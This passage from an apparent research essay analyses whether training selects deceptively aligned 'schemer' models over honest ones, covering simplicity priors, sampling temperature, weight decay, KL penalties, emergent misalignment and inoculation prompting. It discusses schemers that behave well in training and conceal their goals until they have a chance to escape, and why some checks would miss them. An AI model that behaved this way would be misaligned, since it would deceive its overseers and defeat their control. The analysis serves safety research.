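If we hold the bias fixed by allowing at most 50 bits, A is too long, and D has the lowest loss of the other three. If we instead hold the loss fixed by allowing at most 0.008, B and C are excluded, and D is shorter than A. Both procedures select D, as Hubinger's claim implies. The constants have to match, because if we allow a loss of 0.010, B qualifies and is the shortest at 40 bits.

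The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states the general theorem. An option is efficient if no alternative improves one criterion without making another worse. For every efficient option, and whichever criterion we choose to minimize, there are limits on the other criteria that make that option optimal. All four models are efficient, so each has the lowest loss under some cap on bits and the fewest bits under some limit on loss.

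There is a third way to combine loss and simplicity, which is to add them up. Designers do this when they put a complexity penalty into the loss. Training then minimizes

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{bits}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much loss one bit is worth. If $\lambda$ is below 0.0005, A wins. Between 0.0005 and 0.008, B wins, and above 0.008, C wins. D never wins. To beat A it needs $0.008 + 50\lambda < 60\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be more than 0.0008. To beat B it needs $0.008 + 50\lambda < 0.010 + 40\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be less than 0.0002. No number is both.

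On a plot of loss against bits, the straight line from A to B passes through a loss of 0.005 at 50 bits. D's loss is 0.008, so D lies above the line, and for any $\lambda$ at least one of A and B has a lower total than D. If D's loss were 0.004, it would lie below the line and have the lowest total for any $\lambda$ between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The standard term for a model like D is *unsupported*. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about software for weighing competing objectives, warns that a weighted sum can miss such options when the choices are discrete.

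The same thing happens with continuous choices. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. When $c$ is less than 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, far over the limit. When $c$ is more than 1, the minimum jumps to 0, where $\sin x$ is well under the limit but $\cos x$ is as high as it can be. When $c$ is exactly 1, these two points tie for the minimum, so no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$.

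In convex problems (roughly, those whose curves are all bowl-shaped), a penalty with the right coefficient gives the same solution as a limit. Ramirez et al. point out that deep learning problems are rarely convex. They discuss requirements that designers write down, such as a limit on unsafe answers, and not the biases SGD has on its own. But the mathematics is the same wherever the limit or penalty comes from, so Hubinger's duality holds between two kinds of limit and can fail when a penalty replaces one of them.

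Real networks plausibly have both kinds of bias. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes simplicity as a soft bias but speed as traditionally more of a hard cap, because a network's size determines how long it can compute. The difference affects whether a schemer's extra computation counts against it. Suppose a network has room for 10,000 steps, the task needs 9,000, and a schemer needs ten more. A cap alone would not disfavor the schemer, since both it and a non-schemer fit, but a penalty on every step would.

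The duality also has a problem with exact ties in loss, which the arguments for scheming assume. Suppose a saint takes 40 bits, a schemer takes 36, and both have zero loss. If we look for the shortest model with zero loss, we get the schemer. If we look for the lowest loss under a cap of 50 bits, the two tie. We get the schemer only if the cap is at least 36 bits and less than 40. Hubinger could reply that this is what getting the constants right means. But then the frame that was supposed to be about reward gives an answer only because we chose a cap that excludes the saint. A real network's size would act as such a cap only if the network had almost no room to spare.

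Carlsmith's own doubt is more practical. Suppose we want to predict which house someone bought. We know the buyer tried very hard to find the cheapest one but also had other criteria, which we understand poorly and which may do more than break ties. Carlsmith would study the prices rather than the other criteria, even if the two approaches are equivalent in some formal sense. He also suggests that the reward frame may simply set inductive bias aside, in which case the two frames aren't two views of the same thing.

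I think Carlsmith is right about the ordinary case. By duality, the two calculations agree when we can do both, but we can estimate what earns reward much better than what SGD favours for other reasons. If a saint and a schemer get equal reward, though, reward can't help us predict which one we get, however strongly SGD selects for it. The prediction then depends on the other things SGD favours, which we don't understand.

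### A penalty can also be a prior

The Bayesian picture gives another way to write the same preference. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data by the prior probability of the weights, and if we take negative logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$-\log P(w \mid D) = -\log P(D \mid w) - \log P(w) + \text{constant}$$

When the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the right answers, the first term on the right is the total loss over the training examples. The second term, the negative log prior, is a penalty that depends only on the weights. So the most probable weights given the training data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, are the ones that minimize loss plus penalty. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) start from this identity in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Dividing both terms by the number of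 examples gives the usual training objective, an average loss plus a regularizer.

The best-known case is the Gaussian prior. Suppose that before seeing any data we expect each weight to be near zero, with a bell-shaped distribution of variance $1/\lambda$. Then

$$-\log P(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i w_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

L2 regularization penalizes the squares of the weights, and engineers have long used it to stop models from fitting noise. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) interprets a large coefficient $\lambda$ on this penalty as a confident expectation that the weights are close to zero, and notes that as $\lambda$ approaches zero we get back ordinary training with no penalty.

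Small weights aren't the same as a short description, though. The toy network $y = abx$ fits its data whenever $ab = 6$. The squared weights add up to 37 for $(a, b) = (1, 6)$ and 13 for $(2, 3)$, and the smallest total for an exact fit is 12, when both weights are $\sqrt{6}$. A small squared-weight penalty will therefore move the network towards equal weights, but it will hardly change what the network does, because every exact fit computes $y = 6x$. A preference among weights affects behaviour only when the preferred weights compute a different function.

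A simplicity prior works in the same way, since the negative logarithm of $2^{-K}$, to base 2, is just the length $K$. With the loss also in bits and averaged over $n$ examples, the most probable model is the one that minimizes

$$\text{loss} + \frac{1}{n} \times K$$

so the prior amounts to a penalty with $\lambda = 1/n$. We can apply this to the four models. With fewer than 125 examples the most probable is C, with between 125 and 2,000 it is B, and with more than 2,000 it is A. As the data grow, each bit of simplicity counts for less beside the loss. D is never the most probable, because this is a weighted sum too.

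The best model is the same whether a designer adds $K/n$ to the loss or the training process has no such term but favours short models to the same degree. We can't tell from the result whether simplicity was part of the objective or came from somewhere else, and we need a separate argument to decide which of these the word "objective" should cover.

*Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) cautions against assuming that anyone who uses a penalty must believe in the matching prior. A Bayesian can report the average of all the answers, weighted by their probability, instead of the single most probable one. Any such average is also the most probable answer under some other prior, and for some penalties, the most probable answer is also the average under a different prior. The same procedure can therefore correspond to two different sets of beliefs, so it is risky to infer what the training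 process "assumes" about goals from the penalty in a training script.

### Picking the simplest model or drawing one at random

A prior and a penalty agree about which model is most probable, but training may not produce that model. Training might always find the best model, which I'll call minimizing. Or it might choose a model at random, with better models more likely to be chosen, which I'll call sampling. The difference may not matter much if there are only a few models, but schemers are supposed to be numerous.

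Suppose every model gets the same reward. One is a training saint whose goal takes 40 bits to specify, one is a reward-on-the-episode seeker whose goal takes 38, and 1,000 are schemers, each with a different goal that takes 45. These numbers are invented, and they make every schemer's goal more complex than either of the other two.

If training minimizes description length in bits, it produces the reward seeker, because every schemer takes more bits to describe. This is true however many schemers there are.

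If training samples a model with probability proportional to $2^{-\text{bits}}$, it will most likely produce a schemer. If each of the 1,000 schemers has weight 1, the saint, which is 5 bits shorter, has weight $2^5 = 32$, and the reward seeker, which is 7 bits shorter, has weight $2^7 = 128$. The total weight is 1,160, so the chance of a schemer is about 86%, compared with about 11% for the reward seeker and 3% for the saint.

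If we add one more schemer goal that takes only 36 bits, minimizing selects it, and would do so even if the other thousand didn't exist. Sampling gives the new goal 512 tickets and raises the total chance of getting a schemer to about 90%.

The counting argument therefore needs something like sampling. When training always picks the simplest model, the number of other models doesn't matter unless some of them tie exactly for simplest. If all 1,000 schemers took 38 bits, they would tie with the reward seeker, and training would need some other way to choose among 1,001 equally good models. Carlsmith's strict counting argument assumes a tie of this kind. The simplicity argument doesn't need sampling, because one schemer with a short enough goal is sufficient.

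Sampling can also produce a model that no penalty would ever select. With 2,000 training examples, loss and length together come to 60 bits each for A and B, 66 for D and 135 for C. D is 6 bits worse than A and B, so its chance of being sampled is less than 1%. But if there were 1,000 models just like D, their combined chance would be about 89%, even though minimizing the total would still select A or B.

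### Between the two

Minimizing and sampling are the two ends of a scale. Wenzel and colleagues use a *temperature* $T$ to control how strongly sampling favours the best models. In the example with equal rewards, each model's probability becomes proportional to $2^{-K/T}$. At $T = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian sampling. As $T$ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the simplest models, which is equivalent to minimizing.

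A group of $N$ models that each take $K$ bits then has the same total chance as a single model of length

$$K - T \log_2 N$$

At $T = 1$, the 1,000 possible goals take about 10 bits off the schemers' 45, leaving 35, which is below the reward seeker's 38. At $T = 1/2$, they take off only 5 bits, leaving 40, and the result is usually the reward seeker.

| Temperature | Chance of a schemer, 1,000 goals of 45 bits | With one more goal of 36 bits |
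|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 90% |
| 1/2 | 5% | 94% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a low temperature almost everything depends on whether the 36-bit goal exists.

Wenzel and colleagues tested how well networks predict when their weights are sampled from a Bayesian posterior at different temperatures, using one network that classifies small images and another that decides whether film reviews are positive. For both, sampling at $T = 1$ gave worse predictions than ordinary SGD, and lowering the temperature improved them. The best range for the film reviews was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, a thousand goals would count for about one bit. These results don't show that SGD has a temperature of 0.1, because Wenzel and colleagues measured which temperature predicts well, not how often SGD produces each kind of model. Experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD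 comes fairly close to Bayesian sampling in some settings.

### The simplest member as a stand-in

Hubinger uses both pictures, minimizing and sampling, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. When he first describes a world in which the path of training doesn't matter, he treats training as minimizing, saying that it can reach every solution with minimal loss and then picks the simplest one. A little later he cites Mingard's comparison of SGD with a sampling procedure that draws random starting weights until it finds a network that performs well.

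To compare his classes of model, Hubinger first counts the members of each class, then compares only the simplest member of each. He says that under a simplicity prior the simplest member is a pretty good approximation to the whole class. If SGD samples models by simplicity, as Carlsmith takes Hubinger to assume, the number of models in a class and the length of the shortest one are two ways to estimate the class's total probability.

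Even on that assumption, the approximation can fail. With 1,000 schemers of 45 bits, the simplest schemer has only a thousandth of the class's total chance. If we judge the class by that one member, we underestimate it by 10 bits and wrongly predict a reward seeker. If we add a schemer with a 36-bit goal, it has about a third of the class's total chance, and the error shrinks to about 1.6 bits. The approximation works well only when one short goal has a large share of the total, not when the total is spread over many goals of similar length.

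There is a reason to expect the first situation. Suppose each of the thousand goals takes 45 bits, 35 to describe the kind of goal and 10 to specify which of the thousand it is. In a flexible enough language, "the first one on the list" would take far fewer bits than an arbitrary choice from the list, so one of the goals should take not much more than 35 bits. Minimizing and sampling would then both favour a schemer. This defence depends on the network encoding its goals in a language that can express such descriptions, and it would fail for a network that stores goals as pointers of fixed length.

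When training minimizes description length, a longer list of possible schemer goals can still strengthen the case for scheming, but only by making it more likely that one of them is very short. If each schemer goal had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being shorter than the reward seeker's 38 bits, a list of ten goals would have about a 1% chance of containing a shorter one, and a list of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance.

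## Where inductive bias comes from, who sets it and what has been measured

How much it matters that there are many possible schemer goals depends on how training selects among models that earn the same reward. Several features of a training run influence that selection. Designers set nearly all of these features, but only some appear in the loss.

| Source of bias | What the designers choose | In the loss? |
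|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Its coefficient | Yes |
| Weight decay in AdamW | Its coefficient | No |
| Step size | Its value during training | No |
| Architecture and starting weights | The network's shape and how to draw its random initial weights | No |
| Earlier training | The earlier data and loss | Only if there is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model |

### Penalties and weight decay

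The L2 penalty is the simplest case, because designers write it into the loss. With plain SGD, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ changes each step to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla L(w_t) + \lambda w_t\right) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

On the right-hand side, we shrink every weight by a small fixed percentage and then take an ordinary step on the loss without a penalty. Engineers call the shrinking weight decay. For plain SGD, this is the same as taking a step on the loss with the penalty.

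Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two come apart for Adam, a popular variant of SGD. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which stops weights with large gradients from taking far larger steps than the rest. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull too. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the two updates side by side:

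$$\text{Adam with an L2 penalty:}\quad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda w_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t$$

$\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights both equal 1, $\lambda = 0.1$, and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.1 for the first weight and 10 for the second. Under the first rule, the penalty shrinks the first weight by $\eta$ and the second by only $0.01\eta$. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by $0.1\eta$.

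If we ignore $\epsilon$, AdamW's decay could be written as the loss term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\hat v_i}\, w_i^2$, since dividing that term's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$ gives exactly the decay. But $\hat v$ changes at every step, so the penalty would too. In practice nobody writes such a term. A language model's designers set the decay as a number, typically 0.1, which doesn't appear in the loss.

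Loshchilov and Hutter report that AdamW generalized substantially better than Adam on image classification, well enough to compete with SGD with momentum, which had typically beaten Adam on those datasets. They measured generalization on new images similar to the training images. A preference for small weights might also affect which goals a network learns, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The size of a step

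Designers also choose the step size, which acts like a penalty. With infinitely small steps, SGD would move the weights along a smooth path down the loss, called the gradient flow. Real steps are finite and straight, so each one leaves this path slightly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a different smooth path that the real steps follow more closely.

Write $E$ for the loss, $h$ for the step size and $f = -\nabla E$ for the downhill direction. We look for a corrected direction $f + h f_1$ such that following it smoothly for a time $h$ ends where one straight step ends. Following it smoothly takes the weights to

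$$\theta + hf + h^2\left(f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f' f\right) + \dots$$

and the straight step takes them to $\theta + hf$. The two agree up to $h^2$ if the bracket is zero, so $f_1 = -\frac{1}{2} f' f$. When $f$ is $-\nabla E$, this equals $-\frac{1}{4}\nabla \lVert \nabla E \rVert^2$, and the corrected direction is downhill on a modified loss:

$$\tilde E(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\lVert \nabla E(\theta) \rVert^2$$

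So gradient descent behaves approximately as if it also had a penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty grows with the step size.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the toy network $y = abx$. Suppose the network starts at $(a, b) = (1, 2)$ and must learn $y = 6x$ from the single point $x = 1$. With tiny steps it ends at about $(2.16, 2.77)$, and with a step size of 0.1 it ends at about $(2.21, 2.71)$. Both products are 6, but the second pair is a little more balanced. This is because each step of size $h$ multiplies $b^2 - a^2$ by $1 - h^2 e^2$, where $e$ is the current output error, while infinitely small steps do not change it. In their own runs, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to fits with smaller weights.

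This penalty can't rank two perfect fits. The slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, so $(1, 6)$ and $(2, 3)$ both have a modified loss of exactly zero, whereas an L2 penalty is lower at $(2, 3)$. The step size matters because it changes the path training takes, which determines which perfect fit the network reaches. This is a problem for any argument that compares only finished models.

Barrett and Dherin tested the idea on five-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared the networks that fitted the training data exactly, each at the moment of its best test accuracy. Networks that were larger or trained with larger steps tended to have gentler slopes and higher accuracy. Because step size affects other things too, they also added the slope penalty to the loss of an image classifier, so that the penalty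 was part of the training objective and not just a side effect of the step size. The classifier's test accuracy improved by more than 12%.

Barrett and Dherin's derivation assumes that every step uses the whole training set and is moderate in size. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) extends it to training on batches, where each step penalizes the slope of the loss on its own batch. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam. Barrett and Dherin expect their effect to be only one part of the bias in large modern networks.

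*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an experiment to recover Barrett and Dherin's term by comparing one real gradient descent step with the smooth path over the same time. If we instead compare the real step with the instruction "move by $-\eta\nabla L$", the difference is zero, because the step does exactly that. So gradient descent has this bias relative to the loss but not relative to the algorithm the designers wrote down, which complicates the idea that training adds the bias.

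### What random weights already favour

Designers choose an architecture and a distribution for the random initial weights, and together these make some functions far more likely than others before any training. In the toy file example, most files that fit the data contained a short program and a lot of junk. Similarly, many settings of a network's weights may compute the same simple function.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how much of SGD's behaviour this explains. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. After fitting 10,000 training images, the network could in principle label a test set of 100 images in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. They repeated the training a million times from fresh random weights, stopped each run once the network made no training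 errors, and counted how often each labelling of the test set occurred.

They then estimated how often each labelling would come up without SGD if they drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training images. Doing this directly would take far too long, so they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely matches very wide random networks.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the total under both, and their frequencies typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the methods. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and random sampling misclassified 1.61%. If all labellings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and more than half of all draws would misclassify between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images.

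Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, for clothing images and film reviews, and for several optimizers, including Adam. The optimizer and batch size made small but measurable differences. Changing the architecture by adding max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the strongest signal in each patch of an image, made the labelling with the fewest errors more likely under both methods.

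These results suggest that SGD behaves more like sampling models than like minimizing some measure of complexity, and that the architecture supplies most of the prior it samples from. But the tasks were small, and all had two possible answers. SGD produces a labelling with, say, 40 errors too rarely for anyone to measure the frequency, so Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that SGD disfavours such labellings as strongly as random sampling does.

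A larger gap between this experiment and scheming is that Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they label the 100 test images alike. A training saint and a schemer that give the same answers on every test input would count as one function, so the experiment couldn't show how that function's probability divides between them. To measure that, the test set would have to include inputs on which the two behave differently, such as a real chance to escape.

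### Training without gradients

If the architecture supplies most of the bias, training methods that don't use gradients should generalize too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested several such methods in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. One, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a draw fits the training set perfectly. Another, Pattern Search, adjusts the weights without gradients. On small training sets, where these methods are computationally feasible, their test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

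Their explanation is known as the volume hypothesis. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one of them. *Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts this difference in volume but attributes it to how the architecture turns weights into functions, not to the loss. It could replicate the result with a different loss function but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions.

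Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about this result, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two of them. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated guess-and-check on two-class tasks with up to 32 training examples and found that it generalized worse than SGD. They argue that Chiang and colleagues' result goes away when the networks are properly initialized and the loss is normalized. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular physics on larger datasets. In many of their models, most weight settings with low training loss generalized about as well as highly tuned SGD, or better, though in one example the effect disappeared for wide enough networks.

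Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite. Even their smallest network has about 76,000 weights, far too many to check every setting, so they estimated the counts with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each pair of training and test accuracies. It tends to move towards pairs with low estimates, and each visit to a pair raises its estimate. Once the walk has spent about equal time on every pair, the estimates show roughly how common each one is.

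Across three architectures and two image datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce. These networks were tiny by modern standards and their weights were unusually restricted, so the results may not hold for language models. The architecture's width and depth may also matter. In matrix factorization, a simplified setting that theorists use to study networks, guess-and-check provably generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

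### A theorem about random networks

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a network drawn at random from those that fit the data can generalize. Suppose the network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and we draw its weights uniformly from all settings within fixed limits that fit $n$ training examples. Suppose also that some smaller network, with width $w$ and depth $d$, closely approximates the function behind the data. Then with high probability, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example is at most about

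$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constants and logarithms. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, this expression drops below 1 after 300,000 examples, although the large network has about nine million weights. A similar bound holds if an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

The proof is similar to the count of files with junk comments. A small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways, because each weight can vary a little without changing the answers much. These copies take up so much of the space of possible weights that a randomly drawn network very probably generalizes.

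This gives arguments from parameter simplicity a possible mechanism. If unused weights are free to vary, models that use fewer weights occupy more volume in parameter space, and a method that samples by volume will favour them even if they earn no extra reward. The advantage could be larger than one bit per weight. In an invented example, if a working weight had to stay within a thousandth of its range and a spare one could take any value, each spare weight would make the region 1,000 times larger, an advantage of about 10 bits. Saving 50 parameters, Carlsmith's limit, would then give an advantage of about 500 bits.

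But the theorem guarantees only that a randomly drawn network will rarely be wrong on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A schemer that behaves well on those examples would satisfy the guarantee just as a saint would.

### The chance of drawing a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much of weight space particular trained networks take up. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments.) The method moves a trained network's weights in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original's by a set amount. It repeats this for many directions, then converts the distances into the probability that random initialization would land in the region where outputs stay within that amount.

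For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they allowed an average difference of 0.01 nats, a tiny change in the probabilities the model gives to words. They estimated the chance at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1.2 billion bits.

Random directions usually miss the few long, flat directions that contain nearly all of the volume, so the simplest version of the estimate is very probably too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using Adam's running averages to sample flat directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimate is to the true volume.

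Carlsmith's 50 bits correspond to a factor of $2^{50}$, or about 15 orders of magnitude, which is far smaller than the likely error in this estimate. Unless the errors for a saint and a schemer happened to cancel, this method couldn't tell us which occupies more volume, even if we had one of each to measure.

Scherlis and Belrose's method can detect larger differences. They also poisoned an image classifier, as Goldstein and colleagues had done. The poisoned network occupied a larger volume of parameter space than the normal one for much of training, but a smaller volume by the end. The order switched after about 30,000 steps, at about the same time as the loss on the examples used for the poisoning diverged sharply from the loss on other new images. The final difference was detectable even when they ran the networks only on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. That is encouraging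 because a schemer would also behave well in training. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates might eventually help to detect scheming, but a badly overfitted network may be much easier to recognise than one with an unusual goal.

They think SGD probably doesn't sample exactly in proportion to volume in real networks. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to its share of the initial distribution, even if SGD favours some points within the region. They also suggest that Adam and similar optimizers partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions, which would explain why those optimizers often generalize worse than SGD. If so, designers who switch optimizers to save time also change how strongly training is biased toward simplicity.

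### The previous stage of training

Random weights are the starting point only for the first stage. A language model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning then starts from the result. Many developers add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the pretrained model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a piece of text the model produces, $r(x)$ is its reward, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward a unit of distance costs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this objective has an exact best solution, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes as

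$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

Suppose the pretrained model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the designers reward the second and third equally.

| Answer | Reward | Before | After, $\beta = 0.5$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
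|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 90% | 55% | 0.04% |
| Second | 1 | 9% | 41% | 90% |
| Third | 1 | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |

A weaker penalty lets the reward drive out the first answer, but the second stays nine times as likely as the third at any positive $\beta$. For any two answers,

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

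so when their rewards tie, the odds from pretraining decide between them. The odds come from the text-prediction loss, which was the stated objective of the first stage and is now the bias of the second. The designers write the penalty into the loss and choose $\beta$, but nobody writes down what the pretrained model prefers, and they may find out only by testing it.

The formula applies to pieces of text, though, and a saint and a schemer might write the same text throughout training. To apply it to motives, we would have to treat the pretrained model as a mixture of characters, some honest and some scheming, and assume that reinforcement learning reweights them. Under those assumptions, if honest characters started out 100 times as likely as schemers and earned the same reward, they would still be 100 times as likely at the end. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar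 idea, that training on human feedback amounts to conditioning the pretrained model on getting high reward, and suggests that a KL penalty might help make this true.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also doubts that the penalty matters much in practice, because it often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its pretrained starting point. The paper cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the proxy reward used in training, for the same distance, but no higher on the true reward that the proxy was meant to measure. If stopping early works about as well, the pretrained model acts as a rough prior even when the loss contains no penalty, though the exact formula no longer applies.

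### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning experiments come closer to testing which disposition a model learns when the data allow several. In work on emergent misalignment, researchers train a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and find that it also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The training data fit at least two dispositions. The model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, or it could become malicious in general. The examples alone don't favour general malice, so the model's tendency towards it must come from inductive bias.

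In a 2026 conference paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that the general misaligned solution is easier to learn than the narrow one, unless a KL term is added to the loss. The KL term penalises changes in behaviour, so a model that becomes malicious everywhere incurs a larger penalty than one that changes only its code, and the training objective favours the narrow solution. Without the term, both solutions could fit the examples equally well, and inductive bias determined which one the model learned.

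I find this the clearest case in the literature of designers noticing a preference they disliked and overriding it by adding a term to the loss. They could do so because the preference showed up in the model's answers. A KL term would not penalize a scheming model that gave the same answers as its predecessor.

Researchers still disagree about why the general solution is easier. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites papers that trace emergent misalignment to a persona or character inside the model, and another that reports it after training on aesthetic preferences. If a pretrained model already represents a malicious character, switching to that character may take less change than learning an odd exception about code. This would be another way pretraining acts as a prior, with the preference coming from the stories and people in the training text.

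The effect may also be less stable than the first reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment from narrow fine-tuning but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. A small number of good examples seemed at first to erase the misalignment almost at once, but much of this depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The changes they examined inside the networks didn't consistently predict when misalignment would begin. So the data affect which disposition is "easy" through properties a designer might not think to control.

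### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two papers from 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, change which disposition a model learns by instructing it to show the unwanted behaviour while training it on examples of that behaviour. A model told to be malicious can produce the malicious example by following the instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to become malicious in general.

*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) trained a model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model showed no emergent misalignment when tested with no instruction or with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

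The model became misaligned again quite easily when the researchers told it "You are evil". "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also had this effect to some degree. Training had still linked the bad behaviour to a set of related prompts, and tests without those prompts did not reveal it.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, includes a toy experiment with harmless traits. The researchers split 3,372 instructions evenly between training and testing. The training favoured responses that were both playful and brief, and the researchers wanted to keep only the playfulness. When they asked for brief answers during training, the model later kept almost none of the brevity and was almost as playful as a model trained with neutral instructions. How strongly an instruction brought out a trait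 before training predicted how much of the trait training would add. If an instruction brought out more of a trait than the training favoured, training could reduce the trait.

Inoculation makes it harder to say who sets the bias. The designers choose the instruction for its effect on the model's later behaviour, so it is as much a part of the training run's design as the loss is, even though the scoring rule needn't change.

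None of these experiments tests whether training produces long-term scheming goals. A model with emergent misalignment gives bad answers to ordinary questions, where testers can see them, which a schemer would avoid. The inoculated model is a little closer to a schemer, because it behaves well in ordinary tests and badly elsewhere. But certain prompts trigger its bad behaviour, and the experiment gives no evidence that it was waiting for a chance to gain power or knew it was being trained. A test of scheming would need a model that understands how training scores it, and a way to tell whether the model cares about what happens after the episode.

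## Where the objective could end, and what each answer does to the arguments

Designers choose the step size, the architecture and the pretraining data, and each of these can favour one model over another without appearing in the loss. So when someone says that the training objective doesn't distinguish a saint from a schemer, we need to know how much of the training run they count as the objective. The objective could end in at least four places. The writers discussed so far mostly pick one without saying so, and none compares all four.

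- *The reward alone.* The objective is the score the model gets on its training episodes, or how well it fits its training data.
- *The whole loss.* The objective also includes every penalty the designers wrote into the loss. This is the stated objective.
- *The whole design.* The objective includes everything the designers set, such as the optimizer and the earlier stages of training, whether or not they foresaw its effects.
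- *The full selection criterion.* The objective includes everything that affects which model comes out, including things nobody chose.

The result of training depends partly on chance, which nobody chooses. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, several times on the same data. The copies performed identically on some later tests but behaved completely differently on others. Runs like these differ only in random details such as the order of the examples.

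| The objective is | Do a saint and a schemer tie? | A schemer is a failure of | Designers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward alone | Yes, if they behave alike in training | Learning | The rewards and training tasks |
| The whole loss | Only if the penalties treat them alike | Learning, unless a penalty favours the schemer | The penalties too |
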